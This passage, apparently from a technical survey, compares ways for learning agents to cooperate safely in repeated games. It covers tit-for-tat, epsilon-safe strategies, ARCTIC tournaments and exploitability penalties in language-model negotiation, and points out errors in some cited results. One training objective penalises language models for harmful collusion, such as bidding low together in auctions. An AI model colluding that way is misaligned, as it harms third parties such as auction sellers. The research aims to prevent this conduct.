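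Suppose that the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and that the agent chooses between the same two strategies. Compared with always defecting, tit-for-tat loses the agent 1/4 against a defector and gains it (3γ − 1)/(4(1 − γ)) against a reciprocator. Tit-for-tat is therefore better if the agent believes the probability of a reciprocator is above (1 − γ)/(2γ). At γ = 0.5, when another round follows half the time, the agent has to think a reciprocator more likely than not. At γ = 0.9, a probability of 6% is enough.

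Experiments with people suggest that this confidence matters more than the existence of an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, survey experiments in which the game ends at random. One of their examples, which Roth and Murnighan ran in 1978, has the running game's payoffs on a different scale. Its subjects played one repeated game per treatment against a programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a statistical model to 15 later papers with 2,415 subjects, and used it to predict how often people would cooperate in the first round of the same game, both as beginners and with experience:

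| Chance of another round | Confidence needed | Roth and Murnighan | Predicted, 1st game | Predicted, 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | never enough | 19% | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 36% | 62% | 81% |

In the middle row, cooperation is an equilibrium, yet only half of experienced players would try it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is very robust to uncertainty about what others will do. Cooperation is fragile partly because a player who cooperates first can lose 1/4, so a designer who wants agents to reach a cooperative equilibrium has reason to care about safety too. The language models in the CoopEval tests also fell well short of full cooperation when repetition was the only mechanism.

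### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat works badly when agents sometimes carry out or perceive a move wrongly, because one error sets off the alternating defections described earlier. The usual remedy is to be more forgiving, and the two approaches lead to different strategies here.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives two-thirds of defections in the running game. This is the highest rate that does not reward less forgiving strategies, according to a formula from Molander reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two players who both use the strategy are in equilibrium. Against a constant defector, however, either player would average 1/6 of a point per round less than always defecting guarantees, for as long as play lasts. Over 100 rounds, the player would lose almost 17 of the 25 guaranteed points.

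Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It can lose 1/2 to a defector, but then loses nothing more until it has gained 3/4 from that defector, so its total loss never exceeds 1/2. But two players using it are not in equilibrium, because either could defect every other round without provoking retaliation and average 7/8 while its partner averaged 3/8.

Some evidence favours the second kind of forgiveness. In a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, tit-for-tat came sixth of 21 programs, and tit-for-two-tats beat it. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which intended actions sometimes went wrong. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection.

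Errors in an agent's own moves also weaken any cap on losses, because no strategy can stop a constant defector from profiting when the agent cooperates by accident.

### A known last round

If both players know that the game has 100 rounds, self-interested players defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. Nothing done in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation in any exact equilibrium.

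Tit-for-tat's cap on losses doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the end of the game. A tit-for-tat pair also remains a 1/4-equilibrium over the whole game, because a player can gain 1/4 by defecting in the last round, and each player's strategy is 1/4-safe. With these payoffs, both approaches are now approximate by the same amount.

The economist Roy Radner developed the equilibrium side of this idea in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). He studied firms that settle for getting close to their best response. If an industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, a cartel of any given duration can be an approximate equilibrium. If there are many firms and little time, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

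An obvious objection is that a small incentive to cheat is still an incentive. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, make it precise by asking when a player should count the gain. From the start of a long game, the gain from cheating in the last round looks tiny, because the player discounts it over many rounds. But a player who reaches the last round faces the whole of it. For an allowance of ε = 0.01 in the running game, the method of counting decides how long two players who don't randomise can cooperate:

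| How players count the gain from deviating | Rounds of cooperation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Average per round over the whole game | 100 |
| Average per round over the rounds that remain | 76 |
| Total, at the moment of deviating | 0 |

Radner also considered the method in the middle row. A gain of 1/4 spread over 25 remaining rounds is exactly 0.01 per round, so the players stop cooperating when fewer than 25 rounds remain.

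Mailath and colleagues' objection seems right about players who reconsider as they play, and human behaviour supports it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that people learn to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and that the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience. Cooperation unravels, but much more slowly than backward induction implies.

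The unravelling also depends on knowing the game very exactly. Mailath and colleagues prove that if a pair of non-random strategies passes their stricter test for some ε, it is an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ from the original by at most ε/2. In the running game, mutual cooperation becomes an exact equilibrium if R and T are both really 7/8, so a designer who knows the payoffs only to within 1/8 can't rule it out. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible when the number of rounds falls very slightly short of being common knowledge. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, shows that in "smooth" games a very small ε supports full cooperation until close to the end. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not smooth, because a player can only cooperate or defect.

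The objection matters less for a safe agent. If its partner starts cheating at round 60, the agent loses the later gains it had hoped for, but its guaranteed minimum does not change.

### When agents see only actions

The cautious agents in the previous section tripled their cooperation every round because each could see the other's intended probability of cooperating. ARCTIC's cooperation-promoting belief relies on a similar assumption. Most real agents see only their partners' actions, and a single defection looks the same whether the partner cooperates 4% of the time or never.

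This limits how often cooperation can begin. Suppose an ε-safe agent faces a partner that has always defected. The partner may never stop defecting, and then each cooperative move lowers the agent's payoff by 1/4. To keep its expected loss within ε, the agent can make at most 4ε such moves on average over the entire game, so the probability that it ever makes one is at most 4ε.

When two of these agents meet, each waits for the other to cooperate first, and the chance that either ever does is at most 8ε (8% for ε = 0.01), however long they play. Over 100 rounds they would average at most about 29 points each, whereas agents that can see each other's probabilities average nearly 74. The growth argument fails because winnings build up only in the few games where an agent happened to cooperate, and agents can't use them in the other games.

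One solution is for either designer to accept a total loss of up to 1/4 and let its agent cooperate first. That loss is relatively small in a long game, and only one agent in each pair needs to do this.

Agents can also start with smaller exchanges, because a partner can see the size of an exchange even when it can't see the probability of cooperation. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein advise software agents that trade information to split it into small packets and to keep sending only as long as the other side does. If an exchange is 1/25 of the normal size, a cooperator risks losing 0.01, so an agent with ε = 0.01 can cooperate with certainty. If its partner cooperates too, it gains 0.02 and can risk 0.03 on the next exchange, which can be three times as large. The exchanges grow from 4% of full size to 12%, 36% and 100%, as the probabilities did when they were visible.

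This works only if the agents can divide what they exchange. A car at a junction can't give way by 4%.

Agents could also reveal their intentions directly, for example by letting others read their code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties. An agent that announces an intention may have no reason to carry it out. And if two programs each decide by working out what the other will do, they may loop forever without making a move.

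### Leaving a bad partner

So far a cheated agent could only retaliate, but many agents can go elsewhere. Mor and Rosenschein study a strategy called Opt-for-Tat, which cooperates and leaves as soon as its partner doesn't. Suppose that each new partner is cooperative with probability at least q, and that finding one takes r rounds on average. Over N rounds, Opt-for-Tat's expected total is at least

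N·R − [(r + 1)R − S]/q

With q = 1/10 and r = 1, the running game gives at least 60 points over 100 rounds. A tit-for-tat player who draws one partner from the same population and has to keep that partner would expect about 30.

But the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of q. If every potential partner is a defector and rematching is instant, Opt-for-Tat cooperates with a new defector every round and ends the game with nothing, while tit-for-tat loses only 1/4 to its one defector. A designer can cap the loss again by limiting how many partners the agent tries. An agent that stops after 20 defectors loses at most 5 points, apart from time spent waiting, and with q = 1/10 it finds a cooperative partner 88% of the time.

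Mor and Rosenschein prove that in a game with a known end, fully rational players who can leave still defect in every round if leaving yields a lower payoff than mutual defection. They restore cooperation by assuming that computation takes time. A player who wants to defect in the last round has to count the rounds, and the delay reveals its plan. This offers weak protection against modern software, which can count to 100 almost instantly.

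Leaving a cheat also passes it on to someone else, so its new partners need to know what it did before. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, study a large population in which players meet at random and see only a partner's own past actions. In a strict equilibrium, where every player would do worse by changing strategy, they find that cooperation is impossible if players can erase their records, or if the payoffs are submodular, meaning that defecting gains at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector.

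In the running game, defecting gains 1/4 whatever the partner does, and it is recorded the same way whoever the partner was. An agent with enough reason to cooperate with honest partners therefore has just as much reason to cooperate with cheats. This means no agent strictly prefers to punish cheats, and without punishment agents have no reason to cooperate.

### What to measure

Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that several of the quantities that matter are hard to observe outside the laboratory, including the chance that an interaction will continue and what agents know about each other's choices. A platform that keeps logs of its agents' dealings could measure at least some of them:

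- **The chance of another round, after each round.** An average can mislead. If nine pairs in ten meet once and the tenth meets 11 times, pairs meet twice on average, more than the 1.5 rounds that a constant γ of 1/3 would give. But only a tenth of pairs get past the first round, so cheating a tit-for-tat partner there gains 1/4 and costs as little as 0.075 in expectation.
- **The largest loss from a single exchange, compared with the gains from the whole relationship.** If the loss is small, an agent can afford to cooperate first.
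- **How often an agent mistakes cooperation for defection.** Even rare mistakes can make strict tit-for-tat expensive.
- **The share of new partners that cooperate, and the time it takes to find one.** These are q and r in Mor and Rosenschein's formula.
- **Whether a cheat can come back under a new name.** If it can, every meeting with a stranger puts another 1/4 at risk, and an agent that trusts each stranger once could lose that amount many times over.

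## What each approach gives up, in numbers

To choose an agent, a designer needs to know at least how much it earns with a partner that is willing to cooperate and how much it loses to one that isn't. Few studies report both figures for the same agent, and those that do rarely use the same scale. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games that aren't zero-sum, researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents. Every result therefore depends on which opponents the researchers chose.

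### ARCTIC's tournaments

Roman and colleagues offer the most direct comparison. They trained agents with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and paired them for 100 rounds of the running Prisoner's Dilemma. There were four kinds of agent:

- a baseline agent, which maximised its own reward;
- ARCTIC;
- an unguarded cooperator, which had ARCTIC's belief that partners reward cooperation but not its belief that they may be hostile;
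- an adversary, which defected in practically every round.

They trained each kind on three random seeds and averaged the scores over 300 games. Over 100 rounds, each player scores 25 points if both always defect and 75 if both always cooperate, so cooperation can gain each player up to 50 points.

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Share of the possible gain | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
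| Baseline | 25.01 | 0% | 25.00 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.12 | 18% | 24.82 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.35 | 41% | 24.64 |
| Unguarded cooperator | 55.21 | 60% | 9.89 |

An initial capital of 1 raised ARCTIC's score by 11 points with a copy of itself and lowered it by 0.18 points against the adversary. Removing the guard raised the score by another 10 points with a copy but lowered it by almost 15 against the adversary. In a population of copies and constant defectors, ARCTIC with a capital of 1 does better than always defecting if more than about 2% of partners are copies. The unguarded cooperator does better than ARCTIC only if more than about 60% are copies.

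From the scores, we can also calculate how often each agent cooperated, because each cooperative move in this game lowers a player's own total by 1/4 and raises its partner's by 3/4. The unguarded cooperator cooperated in about 60% of rounds whether it faced a copy of itself, ARCTIC or the adversary, so its partners had no reason to cooperate. The baseline agent earned 70.29 against it, while a copy earned 55.21. ARCTIC gave its partners a reason to cooperate, because more cooperative partners scored higher against it. With ARCTIC's capital set to 1, the adversary earned 26.06, a copy of ARCTIC earned 45.35 and the unguarded cooperator earned 50.46. The cap on losses therefore also discouraged defection, which is what designers of cooperative equilibria want.

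The learned version of ARCTIC also changes part of the context. During training, Roman and colleagues gave a partner the sum of both players' rewards as long as the agent's record of cooperation stayed above a threshold x, and only the partner's own reward otherwise. This made the cooperation-promoting belief true in training. After training, the agents played the ordinary game.

### Why the learned agents fall short of the theory

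Safety doesn't explain why ARCTIC got only 41% of the possible gain. Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat would score 75 against a copy and 24.75 against a constant defector. Both scores are better than ARCTIC's with a capital of 1. Even agents with an initial capital of 0.01 would average nearly 74 if they could see each other's probabilities of cooperating.

The threshold probably explains much of the gap. Roman and colleagues set x to 0.5, so an agent that believes its partner will reward cooperation at that rate has no reason to cooperate more often. Two agents that each cooperate half the time get 50 points, half the possible gain. ARCTIC seems to have learned to stay near this limit. Its scores with the unguarded cooperator imply that it cooperated in about 54% of rounds with an initial capital of 1 and 49% with none. Roman and colleagues write that x should be 1 to induce full cooperation.

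The version without initial capital did better than the theory predicts. In theory, two such agents should finish with 25 points each, but learned policies are partly random, so accidental cooperation could lead them to cooperate further. The same accidents probably explain the 0.18-point loss to the adversary. That loss corresponds to cooperating about 0.7 times per game, whereas an agent with no capital shouldn't cooperate at all.

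The training signal may also have been faulty. Read literally, the formula counts a player as cooperating when their own reward is above the safety value of 1/4. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 and so counts as cooperating, while the cooperator gets 0 and does not.

In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is worth 100 points and mutual hare hunting 25, the same kinds of agent produced a very different pattern:

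| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Share of the possible gain | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.53 | 99% | 0.13 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 27.02 | 3% | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 73.36 | 64% | 24.60 |
| Unguarded cooperator | 98.66 | 98% | 0.34 |

Ordinary learners found the stag-hunting equilibrium without help, but then lost almost everything to an adversary that hunted hare.

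ARCTIC kept its guaranteed payoff, but without initial capital it almost never hunted stag with a copy of itself. It earned 94.31 with the baseline agent, which hunted stag from the start. Two cautious agents had more trouble starting to cooperate in Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because an accidental act of cooperation adds 1/2 to the partner's capital in Stag Hunt, compared with 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An initial capital of 1 raised the self-play score by 46 points and lowered the score against the adversary by 0.25.

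These are small experiments. Roman and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores, so the differences of a few tenths of a point against the adversary are uncertain. They also didn't train an opponent to look for weaknesses in the finished ARCTIC agent. Constant defection does the most damage in any single round, but a learned policy may have flaws that constant defection doesn't expose.

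### Guards in other learning agents

Other experiments also find that agents lose a lot of payoff when they cooperate without guarding against defection. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) uses the running Prisoner's Dilemma with all payoffs multiplied by four. Its agent can't see its partner's rewards, so it estimates them by applying its own value function with the two players' roles swapped. It then tries to raise both this estimate and its own payoff.

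Two of these agents learned to cooperate fully. But when one of them played against a selfish learner trained with PPO, another standard method, it earned 0.7 per round and the selfish learner earned 3.7. The first agent could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by defecting.

The researchers then added a guard modelled on Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching rule. The agent decides when to punish by how far its results fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner, and it punishes by using a second policy that tries to lower the partner's estimated payoff. With this guard, the agent and the selfish learner together averaged 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. The result was the same whether the agent learned both policies beforehand or while playing.

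A selfish learner is an easy test for such a guard, though, because punishment can teach it to cooperate. A constant defector doesn't learn, so it could exploit the agent again after each punishment, as it could exploit Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent. Morri and colleagues do not report a test against a constant defector.

The guard was also less useful in a small version of the river-cleaning game, where the players' main difficulty is dividing the work. Total rewards were about 14 for two selfish learners, 18 for a selfish learner paired with the unguarded agent, and 16 for one paired with the guarded agent. The ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain. But the guarded agent tried about twice as often as the unguarded one to freeze its partner, which can't clean while frozen.

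The language models that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment gave up little against greedy opponents. In a game where two players divide items whose values they both know, a pair of these models averaged 109.8 per round, about 86% of the maximum. A greedy pair averaged 82.5, so the models achieved roughly 60% of the possible gain from cooperation. Against a greedy opponent they averaged 82.0, 0.5 less than a greedy model would have earned, while an unconditional cooperator averaged 68.3.

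Piche and colleagues write that a worst-case guarantee "is not straightforward to define in general-sum games". The definition of an ε-safe policy does apply to such games, but the safety value it requires is hard to calculate when part of the game is free conversation.

Piche and colleagues instead used a trained exploiter, which may be a weaker test than it seems. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures how much a free-rider can take from a group of agents that can contest its claims, on a scale where 1 is a fair outcome and 6 is the result for an unprotected group. Agents trained against a fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, while those trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. But the free-rider in these tests was trained to maximise its own take, and the agents could deter it. When contests wasted a large part of the resource, a free-rider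 that claimed every time took more than the trained one. The trained free-rider stops claiming when it would gain more by stopping, so testing against it alone can make an agent look safer than it is.

### How much cooperation a small incentive to deviate allows

The tournaments measure particular agents. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, instead calculate the best result that any arrangement could achieve. Their "exploitability welfare frontier" is the highest total payoff that players can reach when no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone:

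W(ε) = max over π of Σᵢ E[uᵢ(a)], subject to E[uᵢ(âᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ ε for every player i and every fixed action âᵢ

Here π is a probability distribution over combined actions a. A trusted device draws a combined action from π and tells each player its own action. Each player decides whether to participate before hearing what the device has drawn. When ε = 0, this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser version of Nash equilibrium that lets players coordinate their random choices.

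Their Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0. A player who deviates does best by always defecting, which gains 0.4 when the other cooperates and 0.2 when the other defects. The device has three useful options:

| What the device selects | Total payoff | A player's gain from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 |
| One cooperates, chosen by a fair coin flip | 1.0 | 0.1 |
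| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The gain in the middle row is 0.1 because a player has to cooperate only half the time, and then always with a defector. The device can also mix the options, so the frontier consists of straight lines between them:

- from ε = 0 to 0.1, W(ε) = 0.4 + 6ε;
- from ε = 0.1 to 0.4, W(ε) = 1.0 + (2/3)(ε − 0.1);
- above ε = 0.4, W(ε) = 1.2.

Each unit of tolerance ε adds nine times as much payoff on the first stretch of the frontier as on the next. Liu and colleagues prove that in any game the frontier never gets steeper as ε grows, so the first bit of tolerance always adds at least as much payoff per unit as any later bit. In Stag Hunt, tolerance adds nothing, because an exact equilibrium already gives the highest total payoff.

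In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, one cooperator chosen by a coin flip yields a total of 1 and a gain from defecting of 1/8. This is exactly halfway between mutual defection (total 1/2, gain 0) and mutual cooperation (total 3/2, gain 1/4). The frontier is therefore a single line, W(ε) = 1/2 + 4ε, up to ε = 1/4, and the first increases in ε raise the total no faster than later ones. Two players who cooperate independently with probability 4ε reach the same total, so correlating their choices does not improve it.

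Having only one player cooperate at a time helps in Liu and colleagues' game because greed (0.4) is twice as large as fear (0.2), which makes defecting most tempting when the other player cooperates. Without a device, players with ε = 0.1 could each cooperate about 37% of the time, for a total payoff of only 0.79.

The frontier limits how much a player can gain by deviating, but not how much it can lose to a hostile opponent. Under the coin-flip arrangement, if one player ignores the device and always defects, the other averages 0.1, half of the 0.2 it could have guaranteed itself.

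The arrangement also depends on players committing before they hear their instructions. A player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and could then gain 0.2 by disobeying. The 0.1 in the table is an average that includes the times when the player is told to defect and has nothing to gain. Mailath and colleagues object to averaging the temptation over a long game, and their objection applies here within a single round.

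### Penalising exploitability in training

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, combine payoff and robustness in one training objective for language models:

J = u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx

Its terms are as follows:

- u is the model's payoff against a pool of mostly cooperative opponents.
- e is the exploit score, which measures how much adversarial opponents profit from playing the model.
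- c measures harmful collusion with a willing partner, such as bidding low together in an auction.
- x is a cost that depends on the game, such as the share of negotiations that break down.
- The λs set how heavily each penalty counts.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model to imitate the play of hand-written expert strategies, then trained it with the penalised objective. Their best result came from Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, in a negotiation over three kinds of item. Each player knew only its own valuations, and both submitted demands at the same time. If the demands were compatible, each player got what it had asked for; otherwise both got nothing.

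| Gemma 4 in the three-item negotiation | Payoff | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.04 | 0.06 |
| After imitating expert play | 7.05 | 6.03 |
| After penalised training | 10.93 | 0.14 |

Imitation raised the payoff slightly but made the model very easy to exploit, because it had learned to concede on every item. After penalised training, the model earned 81% more than the base model and was only slightly easier to exploit.

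The other negotiation results are less favourable. Qwen 3.5-4B's exploit score in the same game rose from 0.78 to 2.86 over the two stages of training, while its payoff fell. Arumugam and colleagues partly attribute this to trouble with the answer format, and their main results for Qwen use a simpler negotiation over one item. In that game, Qwen's exploit score fell from 1.50 to 0, but Gemma's rose from 0 to 2.00. Penalised training therefore left the model harder to exploit than at the start in only one of the four combinations of model and negotiation.

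A low exploit score doesn't limit how much a new opponent could take. The adversaries in the three-item game follow two fixed rules: one demands everything, and the other demands all of its two most valuable kinds of item. The model is trained and evaluated against the same pool of opponents. The researchers list payoff against unfamiliar opponents as a measure but don't report it in their results tables.

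It is also unclear whether the penalties caused the improvement. The training method, GRPO, runs several copies of a game and reinforces choices that did better than the group's average. If two copies earn 2 and 4, subtracting a penalty of 1 from both leaves each as far from the average as before, so the penalty has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues say they avoid this problem by measuring exploitation separately for each copy, but their printed algorithm calculates one penalty and subtracts it from every copy's payoff. If their code does the same, Gemma may have learned to negotiate better just by playing for payoff. They did not report a negotiation run without the penalties, which would have settled the question.

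The reported figures for Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma contradict each other. The table gives exploit scores of 0.703 for the base model, 0.828 after imitation and 0.703 after penalised training, but the text gives 0.625 for all three. After imitation, the overall objective J falls from 0.761 to 0.455 in the table but rises from −0.297 to −0.048 in the text, so it is unclear whether imitation helped. The results can't be relied on until the researchers correct them.

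### Comparing the figures

"Exploitability" refers to several quantities, which can differ for the same move. If an agent cooperates once with a defector in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, it falls 1/4 below its safety value, which is the loss that ε-safety limits. It could also have gained 1/4 by defecting, which is what Liu and colleagues count. The defector finishes 1 point ahead, and Arumugam and colleagues seem to report this lead. Their formula compares the adversary's payoff with that of fair play, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma it could never give more than 2. Yet Qwen's base model scores 5, which is exactly a constant defector's lead per round over an unconditional cooperator in that game.

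| Study | Measure of cooperation | Measure of robustness | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman and colleagues | Total over 100 rounds with a copy | Total over 100 rounds against a constant defector | No trained exploiter and no margins of error |
| Morri and colleagues | Both players' total per round | Own payoff against a selfish learner, for the unguarded agent only | No constant defector, so the guarded agent's possible loss is unknown |
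| Piche and colleagues | Payoff per round with a copy | Payoff per round against greedy agents and a trained exploiter | A small loss per round can become a large total in a long game |
| Liu and colleagues | Highest possible total payoff | Largest gain from deviating alone | A calculated limit that requires a coordinating device and ignores hostile opponents |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Payoff against a mostly cooperative pool | Lead of a few fixed adversaries over the model | Same adversaries in training and testing, and some contradictory figures |

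## Who controls the setting and whether cooperation outlasts it

Researchers who measure cooperation choose the payoffs, the training and the partners. A designer who puts an agent to use rarely controls all three.

| Designer | Can change | Can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | Payoffs, rules and records in the deployed game | How the agents learn and what their owners want |
| Developer who trains all the agents | Training rewards, practice partners, learning rates and conventions | Often the payoffs of the deployed game |
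| Developer of one agent among strangers | That agent's training and its limit on losses | The payoffs and everyone else's behaviour |

Roman and colleagues have the last of these designers in mind, but the other two also lose control of the setting when agents leave the platform or meet agents from elsewhere. Cooperation then has to continue without the conditions that produced it.

### When the platform owner stops intervening

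Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested whether cooperation would last by switching off an artificial planner. The planner watches two learning agents and adds a reward or punishment to each one's payoff. Like LOLA, it predicts how its choices will affect the agents' next learning step, but it tries to raise their total payoff rather than its own.

The planner first learned to reward cooperation. Once the agents cooperated most of the time, punishing defection required less intervention because the planner rarely had to do it, and the amounts it handed out fell towards zero.

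After the researchers switched the planner off, cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt, but defection returned in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Stag Hunt has no greed, meaning that an agent gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without the planner. In the other two games, an agent does gain by defecting on a cooperator once the threat of punishment is gone. Agents on a platform may therefore cooperate only because the owner could still pay or fine them, even if the owner no longer does.

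The return to defection can also be slow. In Baumann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the pressure to defect on an agent that cooperates with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, this pressure is about 1/25 of its value at p = 0.5. So cooperation that continues for a while after a platform drops a rule is weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

### What ARCTIC changes and what it keeps

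Roman and colleagues contrast their method with methods that change the context. The contrast holds for their exact algorithm but not for the reinforcement learning version, which trains with partners that share in its rewards while it cooperates.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a partner rewarded with the sum of both payoffs gains 1/2 by cooperating, but in the ordinary game it loses 1/4. So ARCTIC's belief that partners will return its cooperation may be false after the move to the ordinary game.

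Roman and colleagues trained ARCTIC and the unguarded cooperator in the same way, in a changed context, but only ARCTIC still limited its losses after the move to the ordinary game. There, the unguarded cooperator lost far more to a constant defector. Only ARCTIC's network receives its current risk capital as an input, and that capital falls when cooperation goes unreturned.

Other methods combine features of the two approaches too. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent also learns to cooperate under a shared reward and uses a protective rule in the deployed game, although its total loss to a constant defector is unbounded.

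ARCTIC's limit is not guaranteed to hold either. Roman and colleagues argue that their exact algorithm is safe, but their only evidence for the learned version is tournament scores, and a network can learn to ignore one of its inputs. A developer could enforce the limit by calculating the risk capital outside the network and capping the agent's probability of cooperating at four times that amount. The expected loss would then stay within the initial capital, whatever the network had learned.

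This limit protects an agent from unfamiliar partners, but it depends on the payoffs. If a cooperator got −1 instead of 0 against a defector, it would lose 5/4 each time, five times what the developer had allowed for.

### Cooperators that fail with each other

Two developers can each train agents that cooperate well among themselves, then find that one developer's agents can't cooperate with the other's. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get 0.

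An agent that maximises the total payoff would choose B, while an agent that looks after the worse-off player would choose S. If the two were paired, they would get nothing in every round, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

Both players would get less than their safety values here. The first player can guarantee itself 4/3 by choosing B a third of the time, and the second can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing B two-thirds of the time. A cap on losses would eventually bring both back to these amounts, but it wouldn't resolve the mismatch between their conventions. These amounts are better than nothing but worse for both players than either way of cooperating.

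Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA and a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent that can pursue different ideas of a good outcome. They compared agents trained together with agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they scored slightly worse than agents trained together if they pursued the same idea of a good outcome, and much worse if they pursued different ones. LOLA isn't given an explicit idea of a good outcome, but separate runs still settled on different ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich-style agents sometimes punished a partner for play that was fair by another standard.

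In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained towards a cooperative equilibrium can cooperate with agents they have never met. But the agents in each pair had learned with the same method, and other designers may use different ones. Roman and colleagues recognise that where several styles of cooperation work, designers would have to agree on one or build agents that adapt.

Stastny and colleagues tried the second option. They gave an agent a list of acceptable conventions and had it check whether its partner was following another convention on the list before punishing that partner. Pairs then failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. The drawback is that a partner who accepts only its favourite outcome will get it.

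### Partners that also adapt

An agent could instead try to learn its partner's convention from scratch. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can do this reliably with every partner, even if the partners forgive all early mistakes.

In their proof, Alice and Bob repeatedly choose among N actions, and Alice gets 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. She doesn't know Bob's strategy. Bob is forgiving in the sense that if Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average depends only on that action and not on anything she did before. Her regret is the gap between the best of these averages and what she actually gets. For any algorithm Alice might use, N of at least 3 and any small positive δ, some forgiving Bob makes her regret at least

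½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

With ten actions, this is almost 0.32 per round. The proof has Bob exploit whichever of two weaknesses costs Alice more:

- If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her only if she plays one particular action, which he picked because she was unlikely to settle on it.
- If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob works out when she is likely to switch actions and chooses at random until after that point. He would match any action that she kept up for long enough, but she almost never does.

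The theorem describes a worst case. Bob has to know Alice's algorithm, and if she may either settle on an action or keep experimenting, no computer program may be able to carry out his strategy. The game is also pure coordination, so neither player is tempted to defect. But ordinary learners can cause a milder version of the problem. If Bob best responds to the average of Alice's past actions, and she has played one action for 100 rounds, she has to play another for 101 rounds before he follows. An algorithm that tests each option for a fixed time would give up too early.

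Alice can still guarantee herself 1/N per round against any Bob by choosing at random. A designer can therefore promise limited losses against every partner, but successful cooperation only with a narrower class. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting the class to partners that adapt only when they expect to benefit. Designers who rely on equilibrium make a similar assumption.

### Small changes in training

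A developer who trains all the agents doesn't have to deal with agents trained by others, but may still find cooperation hard to reproduce. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using two standard algorithms (DQN and PPO) and many combinations of learning rate and discount factor. Most pairs mainly defected, and ending the game at a random round instead of a fixed one did not help.

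Cooperation appeared in a few isolated cases, some of which may be luck. When PPO agents could see only the previous round, a pair with a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9 learned to cooperate. With a learning rate ten times higher, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect.

Barnett and Burden also trained agents with a fixed partner before letting them learn together. DQN agents that had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat began defecting almost as soon as they trained with each other. Against tit-for-tat, an agent does best by cooperating in every round except the last, so the DQN agents had never needed to learn to retaliate.

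The researchers then used a partner that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and defects from then on. This did teach agents to retaliate. DQN agents prepared this way cooperated some of the time but defected more often than not. PPO agents ended up cooperating in about 90% of sampled situations, but by then their strategy no longer resembled tit-for-tat, so a defector could probably have exploited them. Preparing agents with a fixed partner therefore preserved either their willingness to cooperate or their ability to retaliate, but not both.

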